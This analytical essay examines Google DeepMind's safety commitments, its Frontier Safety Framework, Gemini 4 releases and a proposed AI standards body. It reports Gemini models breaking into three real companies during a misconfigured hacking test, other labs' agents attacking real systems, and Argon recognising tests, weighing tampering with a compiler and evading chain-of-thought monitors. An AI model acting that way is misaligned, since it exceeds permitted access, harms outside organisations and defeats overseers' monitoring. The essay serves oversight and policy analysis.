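It is therefore reasonable to say that Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but this doesn't settle whether it broke its promises. Google says it assessed the model beforehand, which is most of what it committed to in paragraph I of the Seoul commitments. It published the dangerous capability results within five weeks, which was late for a product people were already using but missed no date in the text. A lawyer could even argue, though it would be a stretch, that the White House commitment never applied because the model was perhaps not "overall more powerful" than its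 rivals. In Google's own table, it trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a test of fixing software, 63.8% to 70.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a test of factual accuracy. Google would have found that argument awkward to make, since it was advertising the opposite.

Google's record on Paragraph VIII is the hardest to defend. By 9 April, journalists had directly asked Google whether governments had tested the model, and it hadn't told them.

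### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The page now lists 63 signatories. The letter called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust" and said that a frontier system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". It reminded Hassabis of his statements that AGI might be close.

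The letter asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. Say which governments and independent organisations test each model, and when.

The letter is slightly unfair about the dates. It says that only a minimal model card appeared a month after the release, but Google published the short card after 22 days and a much fuller version after about a month. The letter is right that neither version gave any real detail about outside testing. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign's background document, is more careful. It accuses Google of violating "the spirit" of paragraph I, but of explicitly violating paragraph VIII.

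Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. It told both TIME and Fortune that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, only after 25 March, though a reader would naturally take the quoted statement to mean that the institute had checked the model before its public release. Google named three other outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

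Google didn't have to give the model to the British institute. The Seoul commitments ask companies to consider outside tests "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American. But the commitments required Google to explain what part governments had played, and Google took 157 days to do so.

| Information promised | 16 April card (day 22) | 28 April update (day 34) | Answers to the press by 29 August (day 157) |
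|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities and limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of dangerous capability tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether outsiders tested the model | No | Yes, unnamed | Three firms named |
| Whether a government tested it | No | No | Yes, Britain, after release |

The last two rows were complete only because TIME kept asking. PauseAI says none of the technical reports Google published between April and June named the outside testers. Google did not agree to a definition of deployment or a timeline for reports in its published replies to the letter, though it now keeps a dated list of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* for later Gemini models.

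Other AI companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI's report for its Deep Research tool, released that February, was 22 days late, and by the end of August Elon Musk's company xAI had not published one for Grok 4. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it was "not a frontier model". Like "experimental", that was the company's own description of its product. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google partly because DeepMind was nearby, in London. He wanted regulation to replace voluntary pledges. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said before the 2024 election that he would require the leading companies to share their safety tests, but by early 2025 the government had delayed its plans for a law.

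### The May 2026 intrusions

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can hack into computer systems. In May 2026 it ran an exercise in which Gemini models had to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a testing environment meant to be closed. Irregular had accidentally left it connected to the internet, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. In three cases Gemini got into the protected systems of a real company.

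Google says the model caused no damage and stopped each time after detecting that it had reached real companies. Kerns reports that the model retrieved no information from them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that neither Google nor Irregular would identify the companies or the version of Gemini.

Irregular, Google's contractor, told Google about the intrusions in late July, about two months after they happened. By then it was public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That may have prompted Irregular to review its old tests, though it hasn't said so. If Google had been monitoring the tests itself, the three companies might have heard about the intrusions in May.

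Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, though press accounts don't give exact dates. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google had also worked with Irregular on changes to its testing (TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*). The public found out in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked Google about the intrusions and published the story. Google confirmed it on Friday 18 September (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*), about seven weeks after learning of the intrusions.

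### Why Google kept quiet

Google had decided that the intrusions did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its stated reasons were that nobody had suffered damage, that the model had "acted appropriately", in Adkins's words, and that the episode resembled a bug bounty, in which researchers find security weaknesses and report them to the organisation concerned.

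The comparison with a bug bounty is partly right. Google roughly followed the usual practice of security researchers, who tell a company about a flaw privately first because publicity would help criminals exploit it before the company could fix it. But a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to test specific systems, and these three companies had not agreed to be part of the exercise.

"Acted appropriately" is also generous. Suppose a security firm hires a man to break into a mock office but gives him the wrong address. He breaks into a real office, realises his mistake and leaves without touching anything. The firm deserves most of the blame, and he deserves some credit for leaving, but his employer would still want to know why he didn't notice until he was inside. Gemini did this three times, which is less damning than it would be for a person because the model probably began each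 test with no memory of the others.

Google reportedly did not classify the behaviour as misalignment, because the model had stopped. That fits the April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, under which an unknowing intrusion would be a mistake. However, outsiders have only Google's word for what the model believed. Google could let them judge by publishing the reasoning the model wrote during the three tests, with the companies' names removed. That reasoning might not be faithful, but it would be better evidence than a press statement.

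Google did not break a promise by staying publicly silent about the incidents, because neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones require companies to publish them. The White House commitments call for companies to work toward sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments and each other, and Google did inform the federal authorities.

### How other companies handled similar incidents

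Irregular told all the relevant laboratories in late July, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Other companies therefore faced a similar choice about disclosure at about the same time. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Those tests went back to April, so TechRadar's suggestion that Gemini's escape might have been the earliest is probably wrong. Meta had also disclosed an incident involving Irregular by the time Google confirmed its own.

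OpenAI is a poorer comparison because it could hardly have kept its incident private. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August.

The incidents also differed in seriousness. Malicious software from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 outside systems, Anadolu Agency reported, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By Google's account, Gemini did much less, so Google had a better case for silence than Anthropic or OpenAI would have had.

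Irregular also argued, on Google's behalf, that the Gemini intrusions were "the same issue that was already reported" and not "a materially separate incident". That is true if the question is whether Irregular's testing environment was safe, which Anthropic's disclosure had already answered, but not if the question is what Gemini can do or how it behaves when it ends up somewhere it shouldn't be. The two models could have behaved very differently in the same faulty environment, and by Google's account Gemini behaved better, which gave the company a reason to publish.

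In the same month that Gemini entered the three companies, Hassabis described the coming year of AI agents as a practice run for AGI. Google did not learn of the intrusions until July, so he could not have been referring to them. They were the kind of failure that people outside the company would want to study.

By mid-September, news that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations had helped to start an argument about whether the whole industry should slow down. On 16 September, the DeepMind Institute opened with an essay in which Legg, Hassabis and Manyika named cybersecurity among the present risks of AI. Google had known since July that Gemini had also broken into real organisations, though the three may not have known. The Gemini intrusions became public two days after the essay.

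## The Frontier Safety Framework and the pace of Gemini releases

On 30 September 2026, twelve days after confirming that Gemini had got into three companies' systems, Google announced a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon. At first it gave Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, so that hackers could not misuse it, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later it released the model to developers and paying subscribers.

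Google makes decisions like this under its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024.

### What Google tests for

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It names four areas of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment.

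The main thresholds are the critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. In April 2026 Google also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm.

| Area | Type of level | What the model can do | Recommended security against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tracked | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Whatever Google judges adequate |
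| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical | Help the same attackers enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
| Misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | Whatever Google judges adequate |
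| AI research: acceleration | Critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Google added Level 2+, which gives extra protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals. Theft matters because anyone with a copy of the model's files could remove the safeguards.

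A model reaches the acceleration level only after it has sped up AI research, by which time Google would already be dealing with the consequences. Google can test for the other levels before a release because they describe what a model could do.

### How a test leads to a decision

Google has no fixed calendar for testing its models. The tests follow its releases:

1. Before Google first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, it carries out a full assessment. The main part is a set of "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, as an attacker would.
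2. For later versions of the same model, Google does a quicker check after training. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.
3. Google compares the model with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level.
4. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level, consults experts and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards.
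5. If the model reaches the critical level, Google writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can release the model only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be at least as large as the progress models make between assessments. Suppose Google set the critical level at 80 of 100 hacking tasks completed, and models usually gained about ten tasks between assessments. An alert threshold of 70 would then give warning one assessment ahead. If progress doubled, a model could score 69, trigger no alert, and score 89 at its next assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for its safety margin, so faster releases ought to lead to one or the other.

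These numbers are invented, because the framework gives no figure for any alert threshold. Google can also raise a threshold. If a model reaches one but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response plan may be to update the threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be a poor guide to real danger, but a company with a release date to meet has a reason to decide that the test was poor. It would help if Google published the old threshold, the new one and its explanation for the change.

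The governance function can also allow releases to "a small number of trusted testers" without a full assessment if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't define "small". By late October 2026 its Fairwind Program, which gives cybersecurity specialists early access, had 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

### Who decides, and by what standard

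The framework's governance section is three sentences long. In it, Google says it has a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but names no committee or job title. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Kavukcuoglu, Pichai or someone who reports to them makes the final decision.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the AI safety policy newsletter frontierrisk, judged the new version an improvement overall but called this section thin. It also objected that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind (2025) had seemed to accept part of this criticism in advance, writing in its post on the second version that choosing the right thresholds and safeguards would require input from broader society, including governments. Under the current version,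 Google may involve governments "where appropriate". If a model at a critical level poses a serious risk that safeguards haven't dealt with, Google "aims" to inform the authorities, but it makes no similar promise to inform the public.

Google also uses two baselines. It defines the critical levels for misuse by the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it also considers what other companies' models can do. Suppose Google's new model and a rival's already publicly available model would both help amateur hackers a great deal. Google's model would reach the critical level, but releasing it would add little harm, so Google could reasonably use weaker safeguards than the model would otherwise need.

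That is a fair argument about any single release, but the next company can point to Google's model in the same way, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. Google partly acknowledges this, writing that its protections would work for society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and that its recommended security levels would otherwise be of limited use.

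The framework puts fewer limits on what Google does with a model internally than on releasing it. It requires safeguards against misuse only when Google releases a model outside the company. For misalignment and AI research, it also requires safeguards for risky internal uses, such as building security systems. Google can continue developing a model that has passed any of the thresholds as long as it judges the model's files secure enough.

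### What changed between versions

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework:

| Version | Date | Main features | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | No area of its own |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Separate approaches to misuse and deceptive alignment | Methods for detecting and monitoring deceptive alignment |
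| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Narrower definitions of the critical levels; explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable | An "exploratory" area |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked levels; security level 2+; a governance section | Combined with AI research, with a tracked level |

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google published the second version on the day it dropped its ban on weapons work. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes the second version's new material on deceptive alignment.

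The changes in September 2025 are harder to classify as tighter or looser. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. Narrower definitions focus attention on the worst dangers, but they also mean that fewer models reach the threshold. The tracked levels that Google added seven months later cover some of what might otherwise have been missed. As frontierrisk points out, Google published this update without a press release, unlike the three earlier versions. It did add a note to its September post.

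The framework's coverage of misalignment has expanded the most. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, it treated misalignment as an exploratory area, alongside four established ones. Under version 3.1, once a model reaches the tracked level, Google must periodically assess the risk that the model will act against its developers, and the assessment must include risky uses of the model by Google's own staff. If the risk is too high, Google must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

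But Google only tracks the misalignment threshold, so a model that reaches it doesn't need a safety case. Google's definition describes a model that might significantly undermine human control, which sounds at least as serious as a model that is unusually good at helping with hacking. Google treats the threshold as the point where misalignment risks "may begin to arise", and thinks they may become severe once models can greatly speed up AI research. This is defensible if the AI research thresholds come early enough, but they may not, because a model reaches the first of them only after progress has already accelerated.

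### Gemini 4 Argon at the cyber threshold

For Argon, the procedure produced a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's length but found that it often focused on the wrong details.

The critical level for cyberattacks is the most relevant to Argon's restricted release. A model reaches it by helping attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm. Google made Argon good at finding and repairing software flaws, a skill that also helps people who want to exploit them. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, level with GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company.

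Four weeks after Argon, Google announced its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and gave a fuller set of scores. Carbon scored 71.0% on the same repair test, 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google ran these tests without the model's guardrails. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on the attack test, so Carbon was well ahead of a leading rival at the skill that most worries Google's safety staff.

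None of these percentages is enough to determine whether a model has reached the critical level. A model that turns 55% of the flaws in a test into working attacks may give little help to a professional who could have written most of them anyway, and a great deal to an amateur who couldn't have written any. But the amateur may still fail at another stage, such as getting away with the money. The threshold concerns real-world harm, which someone at Google has to estimate from a test score.

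Google concluded that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks. This means that, before Google adds its safeguards, the model may be close to that level without having reached it. In the framework's terms, this sounds more like a matter for an alert threshold than for a safety case. But the wording could describe either a model that is almost at the critical level or one that has only moved towards it, and an official assessing the risk would want to know which.

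Google said the same of the critical level for providing information on biological weapons and of the tracked level for misalignment. These thresholds differ from the ones Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, Google could say in 2025 that its model had not reached the danger threshold for deceptive reasoning, and eighteen months later it was much less sure about its newer model.

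Mowshowitz also urged caution because Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, though he thought the evidence on how much this matters was mixed. In one case the model considered tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, and decided against it because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. A model that behaves well because people would find out might behave differently where it expects nobody to look.

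Argon writes readable chains of thought by default, and Google says monitoring them is one of its most effective techniques. According to Mowshowitz, the model can often defeat that monitoring when motivated to, but it then does worse on hard tasks, which is roughly what Shah and Farquhar would predict. Google avoids training the model directly against the monitors.

Mowshowitz also complained that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always won. He found the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far but wrote that "no one is willing to commit to anything". He argued that weighing all the evidence together works well in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe.

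### Is AI already speeding up Google's research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers the thresholds for AI research. The company found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Two weeks after Argon's public release, Kavukcuoglu said of Carbon that "our researchers and models are working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", Hindustan Times reported. Google says teams using Argon in its coding tool submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents and had to undo almost a third fewer changes, according to The News' *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

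These statements can all be true. If writing code takes up a third of a research project and AI halves that time, the project takes five-sixths as long, which makes research about 1.2 times as fast. That is useful, but probably not what Google means by progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company doesn't specify how much acceleration would count. It says it may judge the research thresholds partly by its own progress, which makes sense because it has the best data, but outsiders have little to go on except how quickly the models appear.

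### How quickly the models appear

The table follows Google's strongest models from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards, with both stages of the two most recent launches.

| Model | Date | Time since the row above | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | | The public, as an "experimental" model |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | About 8 months | The public |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | About 3 months | The public, as a preview |
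| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Due June 2026 | | Never released |
| Gemini 4 Argon, first stage | 30 September 2026 | About 7 months after 3.1 Pro | Vetted cyber defenders |
| Gemini 4 Argon, second stage | 13 October 2026 | 13 days | Developers, businesses and paying subscribers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, first stage | 28 October 2026 | 15 days | Some of the vetted cyber defenders |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, second stage | 10 November 2026 | 13 days | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |

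Kavukcuoglu announced the last four stages himself, in four posts: *Gemini 4 Argon*, a second post on Argon, *Gemini 4 Carbon* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, and opened Carbon to consumers 28 days after opening Argon to subscribers.

Release dates are a rough guide to progress, because a company can finish two models close together, or hold one back and then release both. Google also launched smaller models throughout this period, including Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July. According to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026), it introduced Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen that month. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026) reports that Hydrogen, which Google uses across its products from office software to search, replaced Gemini Flash as the default model in the week that Carbon became widely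 available.

The pace matters because step 2 of the procedure treats a new version of a model differently from a new model. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same large training run. If that were true of Argon and Carbon, Google would need a second full assessment only if it judged the improvement big enough to matter. If not, Carbon would need its own full assessment before its wide release, four weeks after Argon's.

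Google now publishes safety information much sooner. Detailed test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out more than a month after the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the approach to Argon's safety on the day subscribers got the model. But the defenders who received Argon in September had to start without the full report, which is dated October.

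### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never appeared

When Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, it had missed two release dates for the larger 3.5 Pro and still had not released it, as iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026) noted. In September Google said it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. The News reported this but gave no reason.

Safety seems the least likely explanation. When Google restricted Argon a few weeks later, it immediately gave safety as the reason. It could have earned some credit by saying the same about 3.5 Pro, especially in a month when the leading laboratories were arguing about whether to slow down.

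Concern about the model's quality fits the dates better. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and a model that Google had designed to compete in June would have looked weak beside it. Argon was also nearly ready, and Google may also have wanted to save limited computing power by not running a large model it was about to replace. Without a statement from Google, these explanations are guesses, and the delay can't be counted as an example of the framework working.

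### The case that staged access shows caution

Argon's restricted release is better evidence of caution. Google gave the model first to people who defend computer systems, and let them and its own staff use it without the cyber guardrails. Google said that before launch, Argon had found a flaw, missed by other frontier models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide (The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*). If everyone had received the model on the same day, criminals could have used it to look for similar flaws as early as the software's makers could.

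Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. In 2025, by contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

By the time subscribers could use Argon, it had three layers of protection against people trying to talk it into something harmful, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The first examines the request and the conversation around it, the second checks inside the model for signs of disguised requests, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. Google had also trained Argon to stop and ask a person for confirmation. In September, Google had named the isolation of its test environments as one of four areas to strengthen, a sensible response to the intrusions in May.

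Some of this work seems to have helped, judging by Carbon's figures. On one test, Argon had obeyed instructions hidden in web pages or emails in 0.7% of attacks, while Carbon resisted all of them. During coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that went against the model's instructions were almost 80% lower with Carbon than with Argon, Help Net Security reports. Because this was real work, the result is less likely to reflect the model recognising a test. But Google gives only the percentage, not the number of alerts, so Carbon could still be setting off one a month or 1,000.

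### The case that rivals set the speed

Google kept both models restricted for exactly 13 days. If Google had timed each release by test results, it would be a coincidence that two models of different strength needed the same time. A fixed period could be standard procedure, perhaps linked to the government's examination. That would be fine if a bad result can extend it, though so far no published result has done so.

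Thirteen days also gives defenders little lead time. A software company that learned of a flaw on the first day would have to write a fix, test it and get it to every hospital that uses the program, and many hospitals install updates slowly.

Google's leaders promoted Carbon as proof of how fast the company was moving. Pichai wrote that it "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier" and mentioned its first place on a ranking of AI models before he mentioned the gradual release (The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*). The News described Argon's launch as an attempt to regain ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google sold it at half price until the end of November. Google announced Carbon only 15 days after opening Argon to subscribers, so it had almost certainly done most of the work on Carbon before it could learn much from Argon's users, which weakens the usual argument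 for staged release.

The restrictions were also aimed mainly at misuse. Keeping Argon away from criminals did much less to address the risk that it might act on its own, because Google's engineers were already using it every day, including to find ways of saving memory across the company's data centres. Under the framework, Google has to consider risky internal uses of this kind once a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment. Whether Google approved Argon's internal uses before they began would be better evidence of its caution on misalignment than the 13 days.

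Both cases are probably partly right, since Google restricted Argon when it was under heavy pressure to catch up, and then moved on as fast as its rivals. The harder test will come when a model does badly in an assessment while a competitor is ahead. Google would then have to delay the release or decide, under its own rules, that the competitor's model had already made the risk acceptable.

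## Hassabis's 2026 standards body and the debate over slowing down

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he handed over the running of the laboratory, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an American body that would test the strongest models before release and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. Outsiders would then make some of the judgements that Google's own framework leaves to the company.

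### The diagnosis

Hassabis forecasts that AGI is only a few years away, and lists the dangers roughly in the order he expects them. Frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity. Nuclear and biological threats may come next, followed by the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves. He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks if they give themselves enough time, but says at present "we aren't doing that".

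He blames a commercial and geopolitical race that pushes progress ahead of people's understanding of the technology. He includes Google when he writes that "we" are locked in this race, but he doesn't discuss anything Google could do about it alone.

He also repeats his estimate that AI's impact may be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In a comment that thezvi quotes, the economics writer Noah Smith applies this to American living standards, which rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970. Ten times that increase in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of about 48% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than two years, about as long as governments often take to set up a new agency. Hassabis did write "perhaps", and may not have meant the figure so literally.

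### From uncertainty to "cautious optimism"

The central argument of the essay is short:

1. Nobody knows for sure what will happen, and even the experts disagree.
2. The stakes are very high.
3. Therefore the right strategy is "cautious optimism", meaning policies that encourage innovation, reward responsible behaviour and promote international cooperation on safety.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because someone who wanted to ban the technology could start from them too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that Hassabis glosses over what the experts disagree about, which Soares says is whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Aaron Scher, another critic, put the range of expert opinion at 5%, 40% and 90%. The average of those three figures is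 45%, and few people would consider that a reason for cautious optimism.

Hassabis therefore must also assume that careful work can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, which he bases on his belief in human ingenuity. Scher calls that optimism "a vibe, not a trustworthy basis for predictions", and borrows an example from the AI safety educator Rob Miles, in which an asteroid heading for Earth 200 years ago would have killed everyone, however ingenious they were.

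The asteroid comparison is unfair in one way, because companies can choose to build AI more slowly. But Hassabis's own safety researchers consider a test that would catch a skilled deceiver close to intractable, so nobody knows how much time would be enough. His case therefore depends on whether the proposed body could give researchers more time.

### What FINRA does

The model for the body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. Brokerage firms fund it through fees. It writes rules for them, examines their records, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

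An industry-funded body can pay salaries that a government department can't, and it can change its rules faster than Congress can change the law. Hassabis says the funding would have to be large enough to attract first-rate researchers and pay for the computing power that testing requires.

But FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join it. It also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk upsetting any one of them. An AI body might get most of its money from half a dozen companies. If six companies funded it equally, one that left over a bad result would cut the budget by a sixth, at least until payment became compulsory.

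### How the body would work

Hassabis describes a scheme that would become stricter in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its maker becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The body encourages these laboratories to publish model cards, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.
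3. The laboratories voluntarily hand over new models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before its maker can deploy it in the United States.
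5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body takes stronger measures, which could include coordinating a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

Hassabis told Axios that most of the standards body's board should be independent, and that it should include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, as well as representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI labs, and he wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year.

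The phrase "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before release would comply. The body would also need a minimum, or the labs under the most pressure would give it the least time.

An inspectorate that counts chips would have to keep lowering its threshold as training got cheaper. Defining frontier models by their test scores avoids this problem. But Hassabis also wants the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's abilities, which could create a different gap. If the body raised its threshold every quarter so that only the five best models met it, a free model that matched last year's leaders would be exempt, although it could help a criminal as much as they could. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months the hacking abilities of today's best models, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models that no government controls.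 The body could close this gap by tying its thresholds to dangerous abilities and leaving them there even when many models pass. Hassabis's wording is compatible with either approach.

Hassabis intends the rules to cover models from any country, whether or not their makers give them away. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the only incentive he offers foreign companies is access to the American market. That would matter to a company selling subscriptions to American customers, but hardly at all to a Chinese laboratory that lets people download its model for free. China had called a month earlier for a global AI organisation open to every country.

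The body would at first write its tests with the laboratories. Later it would write its own "held-out" tests, which the laboratories could not see beforehand, so they couldn't train a model on the specific questions. In August, Google DeepMind published Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), which describes an experiment along these lines that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. Such environments could in principle let outsiders examine a model without either side revealing its secrets.

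Keeping the questions secret would stop companies from training models for the tests, but a model could still recognise that it was being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said of tests on systems that act on their own, "It's a mess." Since step 4 begins only when the tests prove effective, such doubts could keep the scheme voluntary for years.

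### A powerful model that nobody outside can use

Suppose a company trains a model that is far better at AI research than any model on the market. The company uses thousands of copies to design the next model and never releases the first one.

The model would probably be Frontier-class under Hassabis's definition, which depends on what a model can do. Its maker would then come under the recommendations on security, staff vetting and safety research. But the review happens before a release, and the later legal requirement applies to deployment in the American market, so neither applies if the company releases nothing. Eli Tyre, one of the critics thezvi quotes, asked whether such a company would be exempt, and under the essay's wording it mostly would be.

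This is a serious omission, because Hassabis lists control over self-improving systems among the coming dangers, and an AI system would improve itself inside the company that built it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor long before anyone planned a release.

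Released models have a milder version of the same problem. Google's engineers were using Gemini 4 Argon for their own work before the public could. By the time the public learned from a 30-day review at the end of development whether to worry about a model, the company might already have relied on it for months.

Hassabis's slowdown clause partly answers this, since it refers to slowing "development" and not just releases. But the body would first have to know what a company was developing. He could close much of the gap by starting the review when a model reaches the benchmark thresholds instead of when its maker wants to sell it. Someone would still have to check that companies were running the benchmarks on their internal models.

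FINRA's practice suggests a way to do that, because its examiners inspect firms' records as well as what they sell. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. It recommends giving independent evaluators roughly the access that a company's own risk staff have, with detailed public reports at least four times a year. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it lets them do, and whether its models are aligned.

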